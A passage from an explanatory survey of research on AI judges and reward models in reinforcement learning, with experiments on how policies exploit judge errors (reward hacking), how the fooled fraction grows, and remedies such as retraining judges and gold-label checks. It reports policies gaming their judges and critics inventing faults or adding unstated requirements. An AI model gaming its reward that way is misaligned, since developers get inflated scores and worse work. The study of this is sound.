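The part with K limits how much any policy can gain without moving further, and the part with M limits how much can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other answer. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. When K is larger than the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the judge's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM).

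Under this rule, the limit set by the data rises very slowly as the number of comparisons grows. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

The model omits an important feature of real reward models, which generalise from the answers they have seen to similar ones they haven't. It treats the quality of every answer as independent of the rest, and only p allows for any generalisation, by letting one answer count for several prompts.

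Still, the predicted shape matched their experiments well. Aouad and colleagues took gold labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained model, they found which N, up to 8,192, gave the highest gold score. With the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data show that the gain grows very slowly but don't settle the exact formula. Results for the two larger models favoured √(log M) more clearly.

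Every prompt in the training data had 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-N and a method that reweights answers already sampled. They didn't train any policies, which can learn to write answers the starting model would almost never produce.

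In both studies, the researchers could find the peak because they had gold scores for the selected answers. A developer who sees only the judge's scores cannot find it, because those scores keep rising after the true quality starts to fall.

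## How errors grow when a model is trained against a judge

A judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the judge doesn't change. The rate is an average over the wrong answers the judge receives, and training changes which wrong answers the policy writes.

Suppose a policy makes two kinds of mistake on arithmetic problems. Some wrong answers ramble, and the judge accepts 5% of those. Others are fluent solutions with one slip, and the judge accepts 80% of those. At first, four out of five wrong answers ramble, so the false-positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. But the fluent mistakes earn more reward, so each update makes them more likely. If every round of training doubles the odds of a fluent mistake against a rambling one, the rate more than triples in four rounds:

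| Rounds of training | Fluent share of wrong answers | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 67% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% |

The 20% that a developer measured before training was correct for the answers the policy wrote then, but the policy now writes a different mix. The process also reinforces itself, because as a mistake becomes more common, it appears in more samples and receives more reward.

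Training reinforces correct answers too, since the judge accepts most of them. But if a group contains two correct answers and two fluent wrong ones, and all four score about 0.9, the update won't favor the correct ones. Zhou's self-judging model came to pass a larger share of its own answers without getting more of them right, and the same can happen when the judge is a separate and stronger model.

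### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

The pictures problem came from a larger experiment, in which Wang measured how quickly and how far policies exploit a fixed judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on worked solutions, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using 64 answers per step. The reward came from one of eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each giving a one-token verdict. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge and repeated each two to four times.

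Some judges are stricter than others, so Wang gave each pair its own cutoff, the score that 80% of the policy's correct answers reached before training. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers above that cutoff before training and f is the share later on, the fooled fraction is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

The measure h is 0 if f has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy and Llama-3.1-8B, f rose from 0.28 to 0.76, so h = 0.48/0.72, or about 0.67.

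In the table, "late" means steps 101 to 150. The last column gives accuracy on the held-back problems before training and at step 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late | Fooled fraction, late | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
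| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
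| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

Even the best judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers nearly tripled during training. The judges' overall acceptance rate for held-back answers rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, for example, the rate for the smaller policy rose from 57% to 91%, while that policy's accuracy fell by 8 points. No pair's average accuracy ever rose more than 4 points above its starting value.

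The larger policy gained 5.4 points in the control runs with known answers, so the judges caused its failure to improve here. The smaller policy showed no clear gain in those runs either, so its size or the short training may have kept it from improving. But that doesn't explain why it got so much worse under the weak judges.

Training mostly produced more of the ordinary mistakes that the judges had been missing from the start, not exotic tricks. An AI agent classified 220 of the accepted wrong answers by their first error. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 had a misread quantity. The accepted wrong answers weren't padded, and in most pairs they were shorter than the rejected ones.

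Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to have a lower fooled fraction late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). AUC still leaves a lot unexplained. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, but their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. Wang screened eight other measures for a better predictor and tested the best one on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. Guessing would get all three right one time in six, so this test is weak evidence.

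These results come from one task, one prompt and small models. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the judges had not been trained specifically to judge. Wang points out that the 12 pairs share judges and policies, which makes the interval around −0.69 too narrow. With 200 test problems, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points.

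### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

If a company uses last year's model to judge this year's, the model being trained (the policy) may overtake its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed reasoning judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The policy's reward then kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's agreement with the known answers fell.

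When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited the judge faster. This fits their argument, but it doesn't show that the gap between judge and policy is what matters, because weakening the judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap.

Wang tried to separate the two by measuring the judge's lead as

lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

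where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). For Qwen2.5-3B and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For Qwen2.5-7B and the larger policy, it is about 1.5. If the lead sets the pace, the judge with the lead of 2.40 should hold out at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the other judge. A second comparison that Wang had planned in advance came out the same way, with about 14 steps for the larger lead and 23 for the smaller.

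That seems to count against the gap explanation, but with only 12 pairs in total, Wang couldn't show that AUC predicts either the speed or the depth of exploitation better than the lead does. Comparing the two policies under the same judge doesn't favour either explanation. Every judge that trained both policies had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers and a smaller lead over it, so both explanations predict that the stronger policy should exploit the judge sooner. Under three of the four judges, it took longer, possibly because a stronger policy writes fewer wrong answers, which leaves fewer mistakes for training to reinforce.

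Wang also hardly tested the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, a policy stronger than its judge. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the held-back problems, about as many as the policy. Exploitation began at about the same time as with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so there was no sign of a gap effect, but there was hardly a gap to produce one. Settling the question would require training several policies against one fixed judge, including some much stronger than the judge. Under either explanation, a developer with a fixed policy is better off with the better judge. The explanations differ on whether a judge that works today will still work for a stronger policy.

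### Which flaw the policy finds first

Wang's policies exploited mistakes they were already making frequently. Judges also have stranger flaws. Some accept answers that contain no mathematics, even when they can compare the answer with a reference. A developer can test a judge for such flaws in advance, but the test doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from a flaw's exposure, which combines how often the policy produces the flaw with how often the judge accepts it:

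exposure = N · p · f

A flaw's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of samples per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the flaw, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose N is 256. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time produces 256 × 0.01 × 0.60, or about 1.5 rewarded samples per step. A flaw that appears in 3% of answers and is accepted 25% of the time produces about 1.9. The second flaw has the higher exposure, even though the first would look much more dangerous in an audit of the judge alone.

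By this measure, Wang's policies began with very high exposure. About three quarters of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong at first, and Qwen2.5-3B accepted about a quarter of those, so about 13 of the 64 answers in a step were wrong but rewarded.

The stranger flaws are much rarer. When Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only 19 contained any of the 14 kinds of flaw they were studying. They therefore planted the flaws before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% for each kind. They rotated the rates between runs, so each flaw's frequency varied while the judge's acceptance of it stayed the same.

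In 12 of 36 training runs against seven judges, the policy came to exploit a flaw. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most common flaw in only 2. In three control runs without planted flaws, the policy exploited nothing.

The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, so Lyu and colleagues also tested a smaller share. They planted just two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and chose them so that exposure would give a different prediction from one of the simpler methods. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs. These results are good evidence that both factors matter, but they don't show how often an ordinary policy would find such flaws on its own.

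Higher static accuracy did not make a judge harder to exploit. One judge was a verifier fine-tuned from another judge, and the fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs but the original judge in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the flaws on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

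Exposure predicts only which flaw comes first. In three of the four light-dose runs where the policy's more common flaw came first, the other flaw had replaced it by step 300 because the judge accepted that other flaw more often. It is also harder to predict when exploitation will start. Lyu and colleagues had some success, but Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict its onset in coding tasks. The onset varied a lot between training set-ups and even between repeated runs. In Wang's repeated runs against Qwen2.5-7B, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 51, 88 and 90 steps in three runs, and had not reached it after 150 in the fourth.

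### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues ran their four main judges on hard problems, which the starting policy solved in one or two of eight attempts, and on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets the advantage

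√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

(The 7/8 comes from a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which makes these advantages about 6% smaller than the earlier formula would.) On a hard problem, a flawed answer may be the only one that the judge accepts. Then q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. On an easy problem, an accepted flawed answer might share its group with five accepted correct answers. Then q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. The judge gives both flawed answers the same reward, but the update on the hard problem is more than four times as strong. In the actual runs, it was about 2.6 times as strong.

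A rejected answer also gets a negative advantage, which is larger when most of the group did well. On average, training therefore reinforces a flaw only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a second score:

p · (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The judge might accept 60% of answers that contain a certain flaw. If it accepts 20% of all answers, as it did on the hard problems, the fraction after p is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and training reinforces the flaw. If it accepts 65% of all answers, as it did on the easy problems, the fraction is about −0.1, and training discourages the flaw.

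This score can disagree with exposure. In the example with 256 samples, it reverses the order of the two flaws unless the judge accepts fewer than 7.5% of all answers. If the judge accepts 20%, the flaw with 60% acceptance scores 0.010 and the one with 25% acceptance scores 0.004, because the second flaw is accepted only slightly more often than the average answer. Both scores gave the correct flaw in all 12 main runs, so those runs don't show which score is better. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw by rule and predicted which flaw the policy would exploit instead. Exposure gave the correct flaw in three. The fourth run does help compare the scores, because the policy never exploited the flaw that exposure predicted, and that flaw's 30% acceptance rate was only slightly above the judge's 26% rate for all answers.

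The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference. But developers most want the policy to improve on hard problems, and an undeserved reward has the strongest effect there.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two judges accept every correct total on a fixed test and have the same false-positive rate, about 20%. One accepts wrong totals at random. The other accepts the wrong totals that are multiples of five.

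A policy trained against the random judge earns an average of 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, whatever the answer looks like, so it can earn more only by being right more often. The errors shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8 and add noise, so learning is slower but still moves toward correct answers. Against the other judge, a policy can earn 1 every time by rounding each total to a multiple of five. Rounding is much easier to learn than arithmetic, and once the policy has learned it, the judge's false-positive rate is 100%.

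A real judge's errors depend on the text it is judging, so they are rarely random in this sense. They are dangerous when they correlate with a feature that the policy can easily add, but may be harmless when they depend on something too intricate for any policy to learn to produce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, cites a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from the wording.

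In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy during training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that a judge's systematic errors can slow training, stop it from improving the policy beyond some point, or make the policy much worse, depending on the type of error. Rejecting correct answers in an unusual notation might cause only a delay, since the policy can switch to another notation. But if the judge accepts a whole class of wrong answers, the policy can settle into giving them.

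Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on every answer and used the share in favour as the reward. Averaging the verdicts removes much of the random error but leaves the systematic error, which does more harm.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

If exploitation grows over time, the simplest remedy is to stop training before it gets bad, but a developer can't tell from the judge's scores when that is. Even a developer who could detect the first sign of exploitation might stop too early by stopping there. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs with a judge as the reward, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the sampled training answers peaked.

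*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model. The resulting policy did substantially better than one trained to the end on the same kind of reward model, and better than one trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. But GPT-4 compared the answers, so the measured improvement also depends on a judge's verdicts.

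The penalty discourages unusual outputs, including useful new behaviour. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained without such a penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under one of the prompts. A stronger penalty suppressed this but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, losing most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

### Retraining the judge

A developer can also keep updating the judge as the policy changes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mathematics with a reward model that sees the question, the proposed answer and the correct answer. At each training step, a rule-based program picks one of the policy's answers that matches the correct answer. Another language model rewrites it to make it wrong, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewrite.

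The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120, just as its reward jumped to nearly 1. The updated reward model prevented this. Yet the fixed model was 89.4% accurate on a fixed test, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The updates must have corrected errors that rarely appeared in the test.

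However, the updated model beat the rule-based program by only half a point. The method needs that program and the known answers, so in mathematics a developer might as well use the program as the reward. The method would be more interesting where checks cover only some of the answers, but Hong and colleagues didn't test that.

Where no program can check the answers, people have to supply new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds of this, retraining the reward model and then the policy each time. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but the improvements got smaller. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original policy was safer but limited how far the policy could improve.

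A repaired reward can also become less reliable as training continues. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But performance on the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for much longer than the repair had. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. That risk is presumably smaller when the new labels come from outside the pair, as they did in *Cooper*.

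To help the judge without changing it, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to also act as a critic, which argues to the judge that a solution is wrong and earns more reward when the judge agrees. The best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from known answers, and accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. But the critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it learned to win nearly every argument by writing at length.

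### Mixing in checkable rewards

Many tasks have some answers that a program can check and others that it can't, which is a reason to combine a check with a judge's score. The obvious method, a weighted average, can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the check counts for 10% and the judge for 90%, a wrong answer that the judge scores at 0.9 gets 0.81, while a correct answer that the judge scores at 0.2 gets 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28.

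*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the program's check, and none worked well. Results were better when the check set the range an answer's score could fall in and the reward model only ranked answers within that range. For example, if failed answers score from 0 to 0.4 and passing answers from 0.6 to 1, a failed answer can't outscore a passing one, however polished it is. The reward model can still score a good correct answer above a clumsy one. This protection covers only answers that the program can check.

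An extra check can also stop a model from exploiting a particular flaw in its judge. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to produce outputs that the language-model judge wrongly accepted, a flaw that nobody had planted. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploitation in later experiments. Such patches may only help briefly, however. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a policy had exploited first, this delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy turned to another flaw.

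### Checking against gold labels during training

All of these remedies work better if the developer knows how often the judge is wrong about the policy's current answers. A fixed test can't measure this, as the two reward models in *Cooper* show, so the developer has to periodically sample new answers from the policy and find out whether they are correct.

A small labelled sample can catch serious exploitation. For the smaller of Wang's policies and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the acceptance rate rose by 34 points while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A hundred labelled answers would measure that accuracy to within about 9 points, which is easily enough to show that it hadn't risen with the acceptance rate. Detecting smaller problems takes more labels. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 answers every 10 steps and counted a flaw as exploited when its share had risen by more than 5 points in two consecutive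 checks.

They could check that often because a program did the labelling. Their schedule needs about 6,000 labels over 300 steps. When people do the labelling, the time it takes depends on the task. Sun and colleagues needed 47 minutes per case for computer-use agents, and at that rate a single check of 100 answers would take 78 hours. Few developers would pay for that every 10 steps, yet in most of Wang's pairs the fooled fraction had typically passed 0.3 within 25 steps.

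## Fast verdicts as critiques and step scores

People who label answers presumably spend much of their time looking for faults, so a judge that points out the faults could save them time. But a critique can be wrong in more ways than a yes-or-no verdict can. The fault it describes may not exist or may be somewhere else in the answer, and acting on the critique may not improve the answer.

This program should return the average of the positive numbers in a list:

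```
def mean_positive(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            total += x
    return total / len(xs)
```

The answer for the list [4, −2, 6] should be 5. The program adds 4 and 6 but divides by 3, the length of the whole list, and returns 3.33. All three critiques below correctly reject the program.

| Critique | Fault exists | Right place | Revision works |
|---|---|---|---|
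| The condition should be x >= 0, because the loop skips zeros | Yes | No | No, it still returns 3.33 |
| The last line should divide by len(xs) − 1 | Yes | Yes | Only if exactly one number in the list isn't positive |
| The last line should divide by the number of positive values | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the list has a positive number |

A test that scored only the verdict would give all three full marks. Rerunning the revised program on [4, −2, 6] would show that the suggestion about zeros is wrong, but dividing by len(xs) − 1 happens to give 5 for that list. Another list, such as [4, −2, −2, 6], is needed to show that this revision is wrong too.

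### More faults found, more false alarms

In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code, partly on programs in which contractors had planted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code did. On mistakes ChatGPT itself had made, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critic also invented bugs, and settings that made it find more real bugs also made it invent more. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

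Recent models still raise false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge if chip-design code met its specification. Each of 114 designs had a correct and a buggy version, and the models saw one version at a time. They gave a verdict first and then a short reason, though five reasoned privately before answering. Across 1,368 reviews of each kind of version, the models missed 59 buggy ones and rejected 325 correct ones.

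Half of the code in this test was buggy, which makes a judge that rejects too much look more accurate than it would if bugs were rarer. If only 100 of 1,000 modules had a bug, then at the rates Mahmud measured, GPT-4.1 would catch 98 of them but also flag 529 of the 900 correct modules, so fewer than one in six of its warnings would be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch 99 and flag 48 correct modules, so about two thirds of its warnings would be right.

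Many false alarms came from misapplying the design language's rules or from adding requirements that weren't in the specification. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other leading models, which required particular wording or extra reasoning that wasn't in the rubric. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics almost never invented objections on one set of questions, but on programming contest problems they sometimes traced a correct program wrongly and then objected to the result.

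A model can make fewer unwarranted criticisms without finding fewer real faults. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) tested a system that revises its own reviews of scientific papers. Revision cut major unwarranted criticism by 7.4 percentage points and removed 4.7 concerns per paper, while coverage of the real issues changed by only −0.3 points (95% interval −1.1 to 0.5).

### Tests with known faults

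A tester can check whether a critique locates a fault correctly only if they know where the fault is. Mahmud had two models compare each reviewer's explanation with both versions of the design and the failing simulation. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models judged false. The reviewers correctly explained 94% of the 1,309 bugs they caught.

Llama 3.3 70B was a much weaker reviewer than the average. It flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of all buggy modules, so it caught nearly half of its bugs without identifying the defect. A judge that rejects most code will catch most bugs even if its reasons are wrong.

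Planting faults takes less work than collecting real ones, but planted faults may be easier to spot. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug from a code-writing model and a planted one that changed a single operator. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Errors that a skilled contractor plants by hand may be harder to find than these single-operator changes. Real failures also need checking. Six of the original 120 "buggy" modules failed only because of quirks in the simulation, and they accounted for half of all the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

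*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions, one with a memory-safety flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, and they identified the type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the flawed functions. Since guessing would be right half the time, many of the correct verdicts were probably luck. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but in the detailed results only 19% to 34% of answers contained unverifiable claims.

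Testers can also plant faults in the critique. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) starts from good human critiques of video captions and damages their accuracy, their completeness or their advice on how to fix the caption, one at a time. Hu and colleagues test judges of reasoning without asking people to label every case. They plant errors in structured records of a model's reasoning, which list where a program allocates, frees and uses memory. They report that their own checker, which relies mostly on fixed rules, found 87% of the reasoning errors that ordinary judges missed.

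The fault's location matters even more when a critic learns from rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge rewarded only for accurate scores gets the full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof 0.5, even if every problem it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of such lists to train a second judge to check whether the problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so a list of imaginary problems should earn little or nothing. The average rating of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores became no more accurate, so a test of the scores alone would have missed the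 change. Some of the rise may be reward hacking, because the second judge supplied both the reward and the ratings used to measure the improvement.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies more on human annotation for this check. It counts a problem the judge reports only if the problem matches an error that an expert had marked and the text of the proof supports the claim.

### Whether the revision succeeds

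*RealCritic* (2025) measures a critique's quality more directly, by acting on the critique and checking the result. In an example from *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic found that a poll's web page showed the results too early and that a missing identifier blocked updates to the votes. The revised page passed two automatic checks that the original had failed.

A failed revision doesn't prove that the critique was wrong. The best critique in the table above leads to a program that still crashes on an empty list, so tests that include an empty list would count the critique as a failure. A successful revision doesn't prove much either, because a capable reviser may find and fix the fault without help.

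Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated the critic's contribution from the reviser's. When they kept the draft and the reviser fixed, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers given the same critique followed it more closely and improved the draft more.

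They then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic using GRPO. A judge read the draft, the critique and the revision, and gave a reward from 1 to 10 based on whether the weakness was real, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect improved. This critic produced better results than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. Training the critic and the reviser in turn raised Qwen3-8B's score on a writing benchmark from 72.33 to 76.72. Language models did all the scoring, so people might not see the same improvement.

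A critique can also be accurate but incomplete when the work has several independent faults. Arunkumar (2026) studied this problem in explanations of refused applications in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and already owned a home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model's explanation correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused.

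Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models and calculated from the rules whether changing what each explanation cited could reverse the decision. When only one reason applied, the truth of the stated reason predicted this well for the smaller models, with an AUC of 0.93. When several applied, the AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. When asked whether the reasons were correct, judges passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge found the failures when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, so the question put to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge.

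### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. For the pictures problem, it should give high scores to the steps that find 8 and 28 and a low score to the sum that gives 31. In principle, the policy then learns which step to change.

The training labels can come from people. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) notes that early work in 2022 and 2023 did this, but that it requires skilled annotators and costs a lot. The cheaper method, called Monte Carlo estimation, needs only the correct final answer. A language model, the completer, takes the solution up to some step and finishes it N times. If M of the finished solutions reach the correct answer, the step's label is

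label = M/N

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this the soft label. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search for the first bad step, which saves computation because each round of completions rules out half of the remaining steps.

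*SCAN* (2025) points out that these labels measure how likely the completer is to reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. If a step gives the number of pictures Peter drew as 5 + 3 = 7, the completer may correct this to 8 and still reach the right answer, 41, so the invalid step gets a good label. On a hard problem, a valid step can get a bad label because the completer fails later.

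Suppose 20% of completions from a valid step succeed, as do 10% of completions from an invalid step on an easier problem. The table shows how often each step gets a hard label of 1.

| Step | 4 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 20% succeed | 59% | 97% |
| Invalid, 10% succeed | 34% | 81% |

With 4 completions, the method rejects the valid step 41% of the time. With 16, it rarely rejects the valid step but usually accepts the invalid one too. Soft labels avoid this effect, and more completions make them more precise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also trains on the counts M and N instead of treating M/N as exact. But any number of completions still measures only a step's chance of success, not its validity. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step separate labels for correctness and chance of success.

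Many solutions with correct answers may contain invalid steps. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model acting as critic examined 195 solutions with correct answers and found an error in 181 of them. The researchers had selected these solutions for the audit, so the figure isn't an estimate of how common such errors are. People agreed with the critic in all 20 cases they reviewed, but the critic had rejected only eight of those solutions.

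### A trained scorer and a prompted judge

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined a score for reasoning with a measure of whether the reasoning helps. Their method, TraceLift, trains a policy to write a plan for solving a problem. A second model, which stays fixed, reads the plan and writes the program, and tests check the result. The reward is

reward = 0.5 · test result + 0.5 · quality · uplift

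where uplift is the fixed model's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. This comparison addresses the problem of the capable reviser, because a plan earns nothing extra if the fixed model would have done as well alone.

The quality score comes from a model trained on 6,000 groups of reasoning, each with one good version and several with planted errors. It scores a whole plan at once, not each step. To test whether this training mattered, Han and colleagues replaced the scorer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted with the same rubric text. They kept the same reward formula and compared results for the Qwen2.5-7B policy on four sets of programming tests:

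| Reward | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Test result only | 52.28% |
| Test result, uplift and prompted judge | 51.54% |
| Test result and trained scorer, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Trained scorer and uplift, without test result | 52.69% |
| Test result, uplift and trained scorer | 54.89% |

The prompted judge gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged plans, so its scores barely distinguished between them. Suppose two plans both lead to a passing program and have an uplift of 0.67, but one deserves a quality score of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Those scores would give rewards of 0.80 and 0.60. If a judge scores both plans 1, both receive a reward of 0.83.

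The comparison therefore shows the value of a score that separates good plans from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence about prompted judges in general. A stronger model might have done better, as might an expected score computed from the same model's probabilities. The trained scorer also needed the uplift term, because without it the policy did slightly worse than with the test result alone.

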